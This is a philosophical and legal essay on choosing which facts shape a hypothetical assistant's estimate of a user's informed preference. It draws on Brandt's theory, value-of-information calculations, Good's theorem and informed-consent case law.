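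Sennett also finds it arbitrary that Brandt excludes relaxation but keeps vividness, repetition and good timing, especially since some of the therapies Brandt drew his evidence from combine facts with relaxation. Vividness is the easiest of these to defend. Sidgwick's champagne drinker arguably doesn't know what his hangover will be like until he can imagine it, so a vivid picture gives him information that a sentence leaves out. Repetition is harder to defend this way. Once Dana has understood that her wish began in rivalry, the twentieth reminder contains nothing new and works on her as a treatment.

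### The same fact in different words and a different order

Velleman argues that representing the same fact in different ways can produce different desires. Suppose Dana would know nobody in the new city for the first few months. The assistant could have her picture a free evening with a book and no calls to return, or coming home to a dark flat where no one has asked about her day. Both pictures are vivid and free of evaluative language, and both may be accurate, but the first might make her more eager to go and the second less. "Her desire once she has vividly represented the fact" therefore doesn't refer to a single desire. Adding more facts won't help, because each of them can also be represented in more than one way.

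If the imagined Dana is given both pictures, the assistant has to choose which one comes first and how long she spends on each. The order makes no difference when facts only change probabilities, because a person who revises them by the standard rule reaches the same final probability whichever piece of evidence arrives first. Changes in desire, however, can depend on the order. Suppose the job is worth 10 to Dana, an account of the lonely evenings halves whatever enthusiasm she has at the time, and an account of the work itself adds 4.

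| Order of presentation | After the first account | After the second account |
|---|---|---|
| The work, then the evenings | 10 + 4 = 14 | 14 ÷ 2 = 7 |
| The evenings, then the work | 10 ÷ 2 = 5 | 5 + 4 = 9 |

If a job at home is worth 8 to her and neither employer can fail, she stays in the first case and goes in the second, even though she has learned the same two things in both. An assistant that predicts her informed preference has to specify the wording, order and number of repetitions as well as the facts, because the facts alone don't determine a single prediction.

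Piper quotes Brandt's advice to picture every outcome and its likelihood "as vividly (and equally)" as one can, and his admission that we fall short of this ideal because our minds are limited. Equal vividness is a sensible rule against an adviser who describes one option vividly and the other only briefly, but it is hard to apply to Dana. She has lived through her present evenings for years and has only descriptions of the others. If an adviser gave both the same number of words, her evenings at home would still be far more vivid to her. To decide how much extra detail would make up the difference, the adviser would have to judge how much weight each option ought to have.

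The limits of attention also make the causal test harder to use. Piper cites the psychologist R. N. Shepard's observation that people who have chosen among complicated alternatives sometimes realize later that their choice was not the best even by their own standards. If being relevant means having an effect, then whatever they failed to notice was irrelevant at the time, even though we would naturally say they had overlooked something relevant.

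An assistant could imagine a Dana with a much larger memory, who weighs every outcome properly. MIT OpenCourseWare summarizes an objection by Loeb that applies here. A test based on how Dana herself would respond leaves out information that bears on her good but that she could never absorb. Testing how an enhanced Dana would respond can use all the information, but the desires then belong to someone else, and the main attraction of starting from desires was their link with what Dana cares about.

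### Repairing the test

One repair is to require that a fact's content bear on the features for which the person wants the thing. It isn't enough for the fact to be about the thing, since facts about the origin of tripe are about tripe, but the diner wants the flavour, which the origin doesn't alter. Under this requirement, the diner's squeamishness doesn't count, and neither does the dinner guest's. The facts about the liver do count if the drinker wants alcohol as a way to feel better, even if he shrugs them off.

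With this repair, Dana's assistant leaves out the rivalry unless it affects what she expects or wants from the job. If the rivalry led her to overrate the job, the assistant should correct her opinion of it. If she still wants to outdo her sister, it is relevant that her sister has lost interest in careers. The rivalry makes no difference if it only started Dana's wish for the job and she now wants the work for its own sake.

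The repair assumes that Dana wants the job under some definite description, and that someone can judge whether a fact supports or undermines wanting it under that description. That judgement is about what counts as a reason, and Brandt had hoped to avoid such judgements. The repair also removes much of the difference between his test and the strict rule, since a fact about whether an option has the features a person wants is usually a means fact. And it does not solve the problem of the official, because people want bribes for what the money would buy.

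The other repair is to exclude effects that the person would disown. Before the evenings of daydreaming begin, the official would presumably say he does not want them to wear him down. The diner may regard his squeamishness as a weakness, but the campaigner may be glad that the record of his bitterness stopped him. Brandt offers some support for this approach. According to Hubin, Brandt thought that people prefer to have rational desires, partly because it is uncomfortable to have a desire that conflicts with what they know and partly because irrational desires tend to leave people worse off. Hubin accepts that this gives most people a reason to want their desires to withstand the facts, but only because of other things they already want. An assistant that consults Dana's own view of how facts should affect her is also relying on what she already wants.

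This assumes that Dana has such a view and that it is clear which Dana the assistant should consult. If it consults the actual Dana, pride might lead her to disown any effect of hearing about her sister, just as an alcoholic could reject everything his doctor says. If it consults the imagined Dana after the procedure, she may approve of whatever the procedure did to her, just as the official might then describe his former honesty as timidity. Putting the standards themselves through cognitive psychotherapy doesn't help either, because the result would again depend on how someone presented the facts to her.

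The two repairs work better together. A fact that bears on what the person wants from an option stays in the information set even if its effect is unwelcome, so the alcoholic can't exclude the evidence about his liver. Any effect that goes beyond what the fact shows about the option counts only if the person, as they are before the procedure, would accept being changed in that way. Under this rule, the assistant would leave the rivalry out of Dana's estimate unless it had distorted her view of the job or she would want the origin of her desire to influence her. This keeps the estimate closer to the person who made the request, but it also lets her present standards limit how the facts can change her.

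Neither repair settles which picture of the evenings to use. The assistant could try several accurate descriptions in different orders and see whether the imagined Dana makes the same choice each time. If she does, the assistant can ignore the differences in presentation. If she chooses to go after hearing one presentation and to stay after hearing another, and the real Dana would not disown either way of being influenced, she has two informed preferences based on the same facts, and Brandt's procedure gives the assistant no reason to act on one rather than the other.

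## Value of information as a test of relevance

Brandt judged facts by their effect on desires. Decision theorists instead hold desires fixed and count a fact as relevant only if it could change the person's choice. The *value of information* is the expected gain from learning something before choosing.

To calculate it, one compares two quantities:

Value of choosing now = max over acts of [Σ P(state) × U(act, state)]

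Value of choosing after the answer = Σ P(answer) × {max over acts of [Σ P(state | answer) × U(act, state)]}

Here "max" means the highest value of any available act, Σ means the sum over the possibilities, and P(state | answer) is the probability of a state once the person has the answer. The value of the information is the second quantity minus the first. If the answer reveals exactly which state the world is in, this difference is the *expected value of perfect information*. A less reliable answer to the same question can't be worth more than that.

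With Dana's original numbers, accepting now is worth 4. If she could first learn for certain whether the firm will fail, she would accept if it was going to survive and decline otherwise, which is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Learning the firm's fate is therefore worth 8 − 4 = 4 to her, and no information about it could be worth more.

Decision analysts often picture perfect information as a consultation with a clairvoyant. Van Dorp and Mazzuchi (2006), in *Value of Information*, point out that the chance of the clairvoyant announcing an event must equal the chance of the event itself, which is why Dana's calculation gives bad news a probability of 0.2. Early definitions differed in how they measured the value of information. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, the statistician Robert Schlaifer measured the gain in money in 1959, while Raiffa and Schlaifer,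 in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), used the increase in expected utility. The engineer Ronald Howard, whose article *Information Value Theory* appeared in 1966, used the highest price a person should pay for the answer. Dana's 4 is a gain in utility, so her assistant must also measure the cost of finding out in utility to compare the two.

### Ranking facts by what they could change

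Few sources give perfect information. Suppose that before anyone opens the report on the firm's debts, there is a one in four chance that it will be alarming. An alarming report would raise the estimated chance of failure to 0.6, and Dana would decline. A reassuring one would lower it to about 0.07, and she would accept. A vaguer report might be equally likely to put the chance of failure at 0.3 or 0.1. She would accept either way, because she accepts whenever the chance is below one third. The office could also turn out to be a colour she likes, which would make success worth 11, or one she dislikes, which would make it worth 9.

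| What Dana could learn | Choice after good news | Choice after bad news | Value of choosing afterwards | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the firm will fail | Accept | Decline | 8 | 4 |
| What the report on the debts contains | Accept | Decline | 6 | 2 |
| What the vaguer report contains | Accept | Accept | 4 | 0 |
| The colour of the office | Accept | Accept | 4 | 0 |

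The vaguer report would change Dana's beliefs, and she cares a little about the colour, but neither could change what she does. The test therefore excludes many facts that would appear on a list of "everything relevant". It also gives a cut-off when finding out involves a loss. If the delay from checking the debts means a loss of 1 for Dana, the assistant should check. If the loss is 3, it should accept without checking, although a clairvoyant would still be worth waiting for. It can reject any enquiry about the firm's survival that involves a loss of more than 4 before considering how reliable the answer would be.

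But the values of separate facts don't always add up. Suppose the firm has two large customers and will fail only if it loses both. The chance of losing each is 0.3, independently of the other, so the chance of failure is 0.09. If Dana learns that one customer is leaving, the chance of failure rises to 0.3 and she still accepts. If she learns that both are leaving, she declines. Each fact is worth nothing alone, but the pair is worth 0.09 × 20 = 1.8. An assistant that checked facts one at a time would discard both.

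The assistant also has to decide whose probabilities to use. If Fred is certain that the diamond is in box A, he expects the answer to be "box A", so by his own probabilities he gains nothing by learning where it is. The test would exclude the one fact that matters in his case. Using a person's own probabilities undervalues information most when the person is confidently wrong, which is when they have the most to gain from it. The assistant therefore has to combine Dana's utilities with its own probabilities, as in the evaluations Hubin calls hybrid. If Dana thinks the firm cannot fail and the assistant gives it a 0.2 chance of failing, the assistant should still count the answer as worth 4.

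When the assistant already knows the answer, it no longer needs an average. If the firm will survive, telling the imagined Dana changes nothing. If the firm will fail, telling her lets her avoid an outcome of -20, a gain of 20. The average of these two gains is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 20 = 4, the original value. A question can therefore be well worth asking even when the answer will probably make no difference.

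### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967 that free evidence never lowers expected utility. The result gives a helper a reason to add facts, because a principal who meets its conditions should expect to do at least as well, by her own standards, if she chooses with more evidence.

The idea behind the proof is that someone who learns more can still do whatever she would have done otherwise. Dana can resolve to accept no matter what the report on the debts contains, and on average this plan is worth 4, the same as accepting now. If some possible answer would make another act better, she can plan to switch to that act if she gets that answer, which makes the plan worth more. The mathematical step, as Schwarz puts it in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, is that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. The gain is zero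 if the same act is best whatever the answer is.

The theorem is about expected value, so evidence can still leave someone worse off in a particular case. There is a one in ten chance that the report on the debts will be alarming but the firm will survive. Dana would then turn down a job worth 10 to her.

Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* lists the proof's assumptions. The person must choose by expected utility as the statistician L. J. Savage formulated it, with acts, states of the world and consequences kept separate. Gathering the evidence must cost nothing and must not alter the states or what the acts would achieve. Skyrms illustrates a failure of this condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. The person must also be certain that she will revise her probabilities by the standard rule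 and then choose the best act. To show how this can fail, Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever the evidence shows, and a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion and then picks the worst option.

*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the result to evidence that makes something more probable without making it certain, as when Dana half hears a news item about the firm. Skyrms reports that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the theorem in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages later published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

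### When free evidence does harm

Some people expect to respond badly to evidence. If any report on the firm's finances would unsettle Dana so much that she would decline even after a reassuring one, reading it would replace a choice worth 4 with one worth 0. That is a good reason not to give her the report, but the assistant can still include it in the estimate by specifying that the imagined Dana reads it calmly and chooses well.

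The estimate can also avoid the loss in a case that Schwarz adapts from the philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele. You prefer a crime novel to a biography because you enjoy suspense, but if a plot summary told you who the villain was, you would choose the biography. Even if the summary is free, reading it leaves you worse off, because it changes what reading the novel would be like. A friend who is choosing a book for you can read the summary and still bring you the novel. As in Railton's theory, the informed person has to choose for the actual one, who doesn't know how the book ends. More generally, Schwarz points out that anyone who learns a fact also learns that they know it, which the simple proof leaves out. The omission is harmless in the case of the firm's debts, because Dana's knowing about them doesn't make the firm more likely to fail. It matters when knowing is itself unwelcome,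 as it may be with a genetic test result.

Other counterexamples arise when people treat their own choices as evidence. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A transparent box beside it holds $1,000, and you may take both. Evidential decision theory ranks an act by how good it would be to learn that you had performed it, so it favours taking only the opaque box. Skyrms adds an offer to look inside the opaque box before choosing. Someone who accepts will take both boxes whatever they see, so accepting is evidence that the opaque box is empty. A follower of the theory therefore refuses to look. Dana's employer is not predicting whether she reads about its debts, so her assistant can ignore this case.

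The remaining failures affect the imagined Dana as much as the real one. Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) defends people who care about risk in a way that expected utility doesn't allow. On her theory, an option's value is its worst outcome plus each possible improvement multiplied by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. For a cautious person, the function might be the square of that chance. If the firm has a 0.8 chance of surviving, such a Dana values accepting at -20 + 30 × 0.8² = -0.8, so she declines.

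Now suppose she is offered a free report that is equally likely to raise the chance of survival to 0.85 or lower it to 0.75. She would accept after the better news, because -20 + 30 × 0.85² is about 1.7, and decline after the worse news. Before she reads it, the report gives her a 0.425 chance of 10, a 0.5 chance of 0 and a 0.075 chance of -20. By her rule, reading it is worth -20 + 20 × 0.925² + 10 × 0.425², or about -1.1, which is worse than the 0 she gets by declining now. So she would rather not read it, even though she trusts herself to interpret it correctly and to choose by her own standards. The original Dana would accept after either result, so the report would be worth nothing to her.

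*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that evidence can also harm people who can't give a single probability. Suppose, in a variation on Dana's case, that an infallible agency has marked the firm either red or green. Dana has no idea which colour means danger, so she puts the chance that red does anywhere between 0 and 1. Before she sees the mark, she can still put the chance of failure at 0.2. Once she sees either colour, that chance could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on what the colour means. If she judges acts by the worst value they could have, she accepts before looking but declines after seeing either colour, so looking leaves her 4 worse off.

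Bradley and Steele prefer theories that permit people to avoid free evidence over theories that sometimes require them to avoid it. An assistant would be wise to leave the mark out of the information set until it knows what the colours mean. Otherwise Dana's informed preference would be to decline because of a mark that, as far as she can tell, is no more likely to be a warning than a reassurance.

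### Facts that would change the utilities

Every calculation so far has judged Dana's choices by her present utilities. This causes trouble with the sixth item on her list, the argument about what makes a life go well. If the argument convinced her, the value she places on success might fall from 10 to 2. Accepting the job would then be worth -2.4, and she would decline. Hearing the argument would leave her 4 worse off by her present utilities, because she would turn down a job worth 4, but 2.4 better off by her new ones. The formula uses only one set of utilities and doesn't determine which. If the assistant always uses the present ones, a fact that changes what Dana wants can only seem useless or harmful.

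The argument might instead be evidence about utilities that Dana already has. Computer scientists developed the mathematics for programs that must learn what their users want. In 2000, Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr published a method that gives each possible utility function a probability and uses the value of information to choose the next question. Craig Boutilier later treated a whole series of such questions as a planning problem.

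On this approach, Dana's 10 could be an average, with a 0.8 chance that success is worth 12 to her and a 0.2 chance that it is worth 2. Accepting would be worth 5.6 in the first case and -2.4 in the second, which averages 4 as before. If she found out which was true, she would accept in the first case and decline in the second, for an average of 0.8 × 5.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.48. Finding out is therefore worth 0.48, far less than learning whether the firm will fail. If the burden on Dana of stopping to think about the question is greater than 0.48, the assistant shouldn't ask.

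This assumption is mild when only the assistant is unsure what Dana wants, since she can tell it. It is much stronger when applied to utilities that Dana herself doesn't know. Success must already have a definite value for her, and the argument must reveal that value, not create it. Someone who has never thought about what makes a life go well may have no such value.

Skyrms's analysis of learning suggests a partial check. If a person regards a coming change in her beliefs as learning, her present probability should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later. If she expected the evidence to raise it on balance, she would have raised it already. The same should hold for the value of success if she is discovering what it is worth to her. Suppose Dana expects that a few years abroad would make her value success at 14, but she still values it at 10 today. Then she expects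 her utilities to change, rather than to discover what they already are. But passing the check doesn't show that a change is a discovery, because a conversion that might go either way would pass too.

### Choosing facts for someone with limited attention

The assistant can imagine Dana considering any number of facts, but she may read only three lines before she answers. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study this problem with a model in which an algorithm and a person have the same objective. The algorithm has access to every feature of a case but shows the person only a few. The person fills in the rest from what they know about such cases in general, and then decides.

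In their model, a "naive" reader takes each fact at face value, while a "sophisticated" reader also draws conclusions from the algorithm's choice of facts. Suppose the assistant mentions the firm's prospects only when it knows that the firm will fail. If Dana hears nothing and is naive, she still puts the chance of failure at 0.2. If she is sophisticated and knows the assistant's rule, she concludes that the firm is safe.

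Guo and Spiess prove that finding the best selection for sophisticated readers can be computationally intractable even when the algorithm may show only one feature. That selection can also work like a code, which may badly mislead naive readers. Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers, for whom the problem stays manageable as long as the number of features is fixed.

A true fact can mislead a naive reader. Suppose, adapting an example from Guo and Spiess, that a firm has a debt problem, a legal problem or neither, but never both, and that the three cases are equally likely. Dana starts by giving each problem a chance of one third. If the firm has neither, and the assistant tells her only that there is no legal problem, her estimate of the chance of debt rises to one half. By the measure of error that Guo and Spiess use, she is now further from the truth than if the assistant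 had told her nothing. If it tells her that the firm has neither problem, her error falls to zero.

They tested several selection rules on survey data for 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. They used a statistical model to simulate a naive reader estimating each home's price and other characteristics from the features shown. The error was 1 with no features and 0.236 with all 43 features other than the price. The best fixed list of ten features that they report gave an error of 0.385. Choosing ten features separately for each home, and taking into account at each step those already chosen, cut the error to 0.160, which was lower than with all 43. Choosing ten for each home on their individual merits gave a higher error, 0.302, because the chosen features overlapped.

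Guo and Spiess attribute this surprising result to the weakly related features, which can distort the reader's estimate of the price. Unlike an ordinary adviser, the rule also had access to the true values, including the recorded price, which the reader never saw. It scored each feature by how much closer it brought the reader to those values, so it could pick features that pointed towards the right price and leave out accurate ones that pointed away from it. Dana's assistant has no record of how the job will turn out, so to choose facts in the same way, it would have to score them against its own prediction. It could then lead her to that prediction, right or wrong, by telling her only true things.

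## Material facts in the law of informed consent

Doctors can lead patients to a choice by deciding which true things to tell them. Courts have set limits on this in lawsuits brought by patients whose operations harmed them in ways nobody had warned them about. The limits depend on *materiality*, the legal test of whether a fact matters enough to a decision that the doctor must disclose it. Judges have measured materiality by what a responsible doctor would mention, or by what either a reasonable person in the patient's position or the particular patient would find significant.

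### What a responsible doctor would mention

English courts used to judge a doctor's warnings by the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case. Under this test, a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors do something different. Many American courts similarly judged a doctor's warnings by what doctors in the same community customarily told their patients.

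The Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Largey v. Rothman* (1988) gives the usual arguments for this professional standard. Supporters of the standard held that only a physician can judge how a risk might affect a patient in body and mind, and that doctors would otherwise waste time going through every possible danger. In that case, Janice Largey had agreed to a biopsy after her doctor found a mass in her breast. The surgeon also removed lymph nodes from her armpit, and about six weeks later her arm and hand swelled because fluid no longer drained from them properly. The surgeon had not mentioned this risk. Her experts testified that he should have, and his testified that it was too rare to discuss.

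The jury had to decide what reasonable doctors would have told the patient, and it found for the surgeon. The Supreme Court of New Jersey ordered a new trial, at which the jury would decide whether the risk would have influenced a prudent patient. One of the court's reasons was that, under the professional standard, a patient needed a doctor to testify about what doctors normally disclose, and few were willing to testify against a colleague.

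### What a reasonable patient would find significant

The New Jersey judges took their new question from *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a ruling by the federal court of appeals in Washington, D.C. In February 1959 a neurosurgeon, William Spence, operated on the spine of nineteen-year-old Jerry Canterbury for a suspected ruptured disc. When Canterbury's mother asked beforehand whether the operation was serious, Spence told her it was no more serious than any other. The day after the operation, Canterbury slipped off his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. He still needed crutches at the trial nine years later.

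Spence testified that about 1 per cent of these operations lead to paralysis, even without a fall. He thought it bad practice to tell patients this, because it might deter them from surgery they needed or upset them enough to worsen the result. The trial judge ended the case before it reached the jury, but the D.C. Circuit ordered a new trial. It reasoned that doctors must disclose risks because patients have a right to decide, so how much they must disclose depends on what the patient needs to make the decision. The judges also doubted that doctors had any settled custom about warnings. They thought witnesses who described one might only be giving their own opinions, and that courts might mistake the lack of a custom for a custom of silence.

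The court defined a material risk as one that would probably matter to a reasonable person deciding in the patient's circumstances, as far as the doctor knew or should have known them. The definition also covers a "cluster of risks", so it includes facts that matter only in combination, like Dana's employer losing both of its large customers. The court refused to require "full" disclosure because it thought this unrealistic for doctors and generally useless to patients. A doctor need not mention dangers that everyone knows about, such as infection, or those the patient has already discovered.

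The judges admitted that it would be best for patients if doctors had to disclose whatever the individual patient would consider significant. They rejected this rule because a doctor could hardly know what that was, and it seemed unfair to hold him liable for guessing wrong.

### What this patient would find significant

Twenty years later, the High Court of Australia's *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992) partly adopted the rule that the American judges had thought too demanding. Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since an injury at age nine. Christopher Rogers, an eye surgeon, advised an operation that would improve the eye's appearance and probably restore significant sight. The operation did not help her right eye, and it caused an inflammation called sympathetic ophthalmia in her left eye, which lost all its sight. The inflammation occurs in about one in 14,000 such operations,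 and slightly more often after an earlier injury like hers.

Whitaker had questioned Rogers "incessantly" about possible complications. She had asked whether something could cover her good eye during surgery to protect it. She never asked whether an operation on one eye could affect the other, and some doctors testified that a warning would have been called for only if she had. The court found this view curious. It held that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that the particular patient would be likely to attach significance to it. Other complications, such as a detached retina, were more common, but damage to the good eye was the only one that could leave her without sight in both eyes.

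The judges thought the reasonable-person test might have led to the same result, since anyone with only one good eye would worry about losing it in an elective operation. They also quoted the Supreme Court of Canada's warning, in *Reibl v. Hughes* (1980), that if medical experts decided which risks were material, the profession would set the limits of its own duty.

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court adopted both parts of the Australian test. Nadine Montgomery was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, which tends to make babies large, particularly around the shoulders. Diabetic mothers have a 9 to 10 per cent chance of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's head emerges but the shoulders are too wide to follow. When this happens, the chance of damage to the nerves of the baby's arm is about 0.2 per cent, and the chance that the umbilical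 cord will be trapped long enough to cause cerebral palsy or death is below 0.1 per cent.

Montgomery told her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan did not mention shoulder dystocia. She later said that the risk of a grave injury was very small and that if she raised it, "everyone would ask for a caesarean section", which she thought was not in mothers' interests. During the birth in 1999, the baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was short of oxygen for twelve minutes. He has cerebral palsy affecting all four limbs, and one arm is paralysed.

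The UK Supreme Court held that a risk is material if "a reasonable person in the patient's position" would probably find it significant, or if the doctor knows or ought to know that "the particular patient" would. The Scottish courts had found that no warning was necessary because they had considered only the small risk of a grave injury to the baby. The Supreme Court started from the far larger risk of shoulder dystocia itself, which was frightening and dangerous for the mother even if the baby was unharmed. The size of a risk therefore depends on how one describes the event. A doctor who mentioned only the chance of cerebral palsy would have given a true figure but left out most of what Montgomery had reason to fear.

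The court added that materiality depends on more than the percentage chance of harm. It also depends on how the harm would affect the patient's life, how much the benefits of the treatment matter to her, and what the alternatives and their risks are. A one in 14,000 chance was material for Whitaker because of what she stood to lose, but a larger chance of something trivial might not be material for anyone.

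### Facts and options that doctors may leave out

Under the therapeutic exception, a doctor may keep a risk from a patient if he reasonably believes that disclosing it would seriously damage her health. The D.C. Circuit had in mind patients who become so ill or distraught at the news that they can't make a rational decision. The exception doesn't allow a doctor to keep quiet because the patient might refuse a treatment he thinks she needs, so the UK Supreme Court refused to apply it to McLellan's silence. Justice Gaudron, who wrote separately in the High Court of Australia, would have limited any such privilege to emergencies and to patients who cannot take in or properly weigh the information.

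The exception limits what doctors tell people, but it gives no reason to leave a fact out of an estimate, because the imagined Dana can read an upsetting report calmly. The UK court's warning that a doctor does not fulfil the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" gives no reason either. An imagined patient can read any amount of technical information, as long as the estimator knows what the real patient would make of it if she understood it.

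A doctor also has no duty to discuss the risks with a patient who makes clear that she would rather not discuss them. Deciding whether she means it takes some judgement, but not medical knowledge.

A broader limit is that doctors must tell patients only about reasonable alternatives to the treatment they recommend. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court settled who decides which alternatives are reasonable. Neil McCulloch, 39, went into hospital twice with chest pains. His cardiologist did not suggest anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, because he was not in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation close to the heart. He died of a cardiac arrest the day after he went home. Some doctors would have prescribed the drugs, but a responsible body of medical opinion supported her decision.

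The court held that the Bolam test governs this stage. It gave the example of a diagnosis with ten possible treatments, of which the doctor considers four reasonable. If responsible medical opinion supports ruling out the other six, she need not mention them, even if other responsible doctors would have offered them. She must explain all four reasonable treatments, with their advantages, disadvantages and material risks, and the option of no treatment if that is reasonable.

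McCulloch's family argued before the UK Supreme Court that a doctor's opinion of what suits a patient contains a value judgement that the patient may not share. Lady Hale had found such a judgement in the earlier case, in McLellan's view that caesareans were not in mothers' interests, which gives the argument some force. The court replied that the family's rule would make doctors describe treatments they considered inappropriate, overload patients with information, and leave doctors unsure what the law required. These are good reasons for someone to shorten the list of treatments, but whoever does so has a large influence on the patient's choice.

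Dana's assistant has the same influence. If it compares only accepting and declining the offer, the imagined Dana cannot choose to ask the employer for a later start date or a guarantee of her salary, however carefully the assistant selects facts about the job.

### Whether the choice of standard affects verdicts

The choice between the professional standard and the patient standard might make little difference in practice if doctors already told patients what they wanted to know. Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Geographic Variation in Informed Consent Law* by comparing American states. At the end of 2002, 25 states and the District of Columbia used a patient standard, 23 states used a professional one, and Colorado and Georgia mixed the two.

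The researchers searched summaries of jury verdicts from 1985 to 2002 for the term "informed consent". More than half of the reports came from California, so they used a random sample of 200 from that state. They then removed duplicates, cases that did not allege a failure of consent, and cases in which negligent treatment might explain the verdict, which left 714 verdicts from 25 states. Their main comparison used the 555 cases in which a patient claimed a surgeon had not disclosed a risk. Four surgeons read the cases and rated how severe each injury was and how likely the operation was to have caused it.

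Patients won 27 per cent of these informed consent cases in states with a patient standard and 17 per cent in states with a professional standard. In other malpractice cases from the same states, patients won 36 and 37 per cent respectively, which suggests that the gap was not due to juries in the first group being kinder to patients in general. After adjustment for the risk, the severity of the injury and several other features, the odds of a win for the patient were 2.15 times as high under the patient standard (95 per cent confidence interval 1.32 to 3.50). Under either standard, patients were less likely to win when the risk was rarer. They won 43 per cent of cases when the surgeons put the risk at about 1 in 10, and 10 per cent when they put it at about 1 in 5,000.

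The design has weaknesses. Only about 5 to 15 per cent of malpractice claims end in a verdict, and two surgeons rating the same case agreed on its risk rating only 42 per cent of the time. Lawyers may also take weaker cases to trial in states where the law favours patients, but that would lower the success rate there, so it would be more likely to hide part of the difference than to create it.

Studdert and colleagues take the gap as a hint that doctors customarily disclose less than patients expect. The gap is better evidence that the standard matters than of what patients want, because jurors already know about the injury when they decide what a reasonable patient would have found significant. A verdict also combines two findings, since to win, a patient has to show both that the doctor left out a material fact and that hearing it would have changed her decision.

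### Significant facts and decisive facts

Lawyers call the second requirement causation. The D.C. Circuit wrote that a patient who would have had the operation even knowing the risk "obviously has no complaint", even if the doctor should have told him about it. A fact can be significant to someone, in that they would want to weigh it, without changing their decision.

If the vaguer of the two reports on Dana's employer puts the chance of failure at 0.3, the value of accepting falls from 4 to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (-20) = 1. Dana would still accept, so the report's value of information is zero, but it is material because most people would want to know about something that cut the value of a job by three quarters.

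To decide whether a fact was decisive, a court has to estimate what the patient would have chosen if informed. The D.C. Circuit chose an objective test, which asks what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided. It did not trust patients' own answers because they have already suffered the injury and may be bitter, and even an honest answer is hardly more than a guess.

In *Arena v. Gingrich* (1987), the Oregon Court of Appeals rejected this test. A surgeon had told a patient about two standard operations for a hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up through the diaphragm, but then performed a third, implanting a ring at the base of her oesophagus. The trial judge told the jury that she could not win her informed consent claim if a prudent person in her position would have agreed to the operation. The appeal court wrote that a patient "is not required to exercise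 the right in a reasonable or prudent way". Competent adults may refuse treatment that nearly everyone else would accept, so a jury should ask what this patient would have done.

The two tests can disagree in Dana's case. Suppose the chance of failure is 0.3, and a prudent person in her position would value failure at -30, while Dana values it at -20. For the prudent person, accepting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (-30) = -2, so under the objective test the report would have led to a refusal. For Dana, accepting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (-20) = 1, so by her own utilities she would have accepted.

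The Oregon court also called the objective test circular. It argued that if a fact is material to a reasonable person's decision, one cannot then say that the person would have made the same decision without it. Judge Deits pointed out in her dissent that a reasonable patient might seriously weigh a fact and still agree to the treatment. She was right, as the vaguer report shows, but this does not answer the court's main objection. She also argued that the subjective test is just as hypothetical as the objective one, because nobody can observe what the patient would have done. That makes the subjective question harder to answer, but it is still the right question.

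The majority did not make jurors take the patient's word for what she would have done. They could consider what prudent people would do, both as evidence of her choice and to judge whether to believe her. An assistant can sensibly use information about other people in the same way. If nine in ten people with Dana's offer would decline after reading a report on the debts, that is a reason to expect Dana to decline too, but it counts for less the more the assistant knows about how she differs from them.

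In the Scottish case, the prediction also depended on what the courts imagined the patient had been told. The trial judge found that Montgomery would not have chosen a caesarean even if McLellan had warned her of the very small risk of a grave injury. The UK Supreme Court held that the judge should have asked what she would have done after an unpressured discussion of shoulder dystocia, its possible consequences and the alternative of a caesarean. It concluded that she would probably have chosen the caesarean, and nobody disputed that her son would then have been born unharmed.

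The result changed partly because the information set changed, and partly because the trial judge had overlooked McLellan's testimony about what Montgomery would have chosen. The judge had doubted Montgomery's own evidence, thinking that hindsight had affected it. But McLellan had testified that if she had raised the risk, Montgomery "would have no doubt requested a caesarean section". That was her reason for not raising it, and it became the best evidence that a warning would have changed Montgomery's decision.

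### From disclosure to prediction

Dana's assistant could use any of the three standards to choose what the imagined Dana knows: what a responsible careers adviser would mention, what a reasonable person with her offer would find significant, or what Dana herself would. The adviser's expertise can identify what could go wrong and how likely it is, but it doesn't settle which of those risks matter to Dana. Similarly, the UK Supreme Court left it to doctors to identify risks, but not to decide which ones to discuss.

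The assistant has good reason to prefer the third standard. The American judges rejected it because they thought it unfair to blame a doctor for not knowing a patient's mind. That objection doesn't apply to an estimate, which is inaccurate if it ignores something important to Dana, even if nobody could have known about it. The assistant may also have years of her messages to draw on. If she has asked several times how quickly she could get home to see her parents, the assistant should include flight times and visa rules, even if she never asked about either. When it knows little about her, it can fall back on what a reasonable person would want to know.

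The judges chose the objective test of causation because they worried about patients who testify after an injury, with money at stake. That reason doesn't apply to the assistant either, because it makes its estimate before Dana has gone anywhere. It can therefore ask the Oregon court's question about the person it is acting for.

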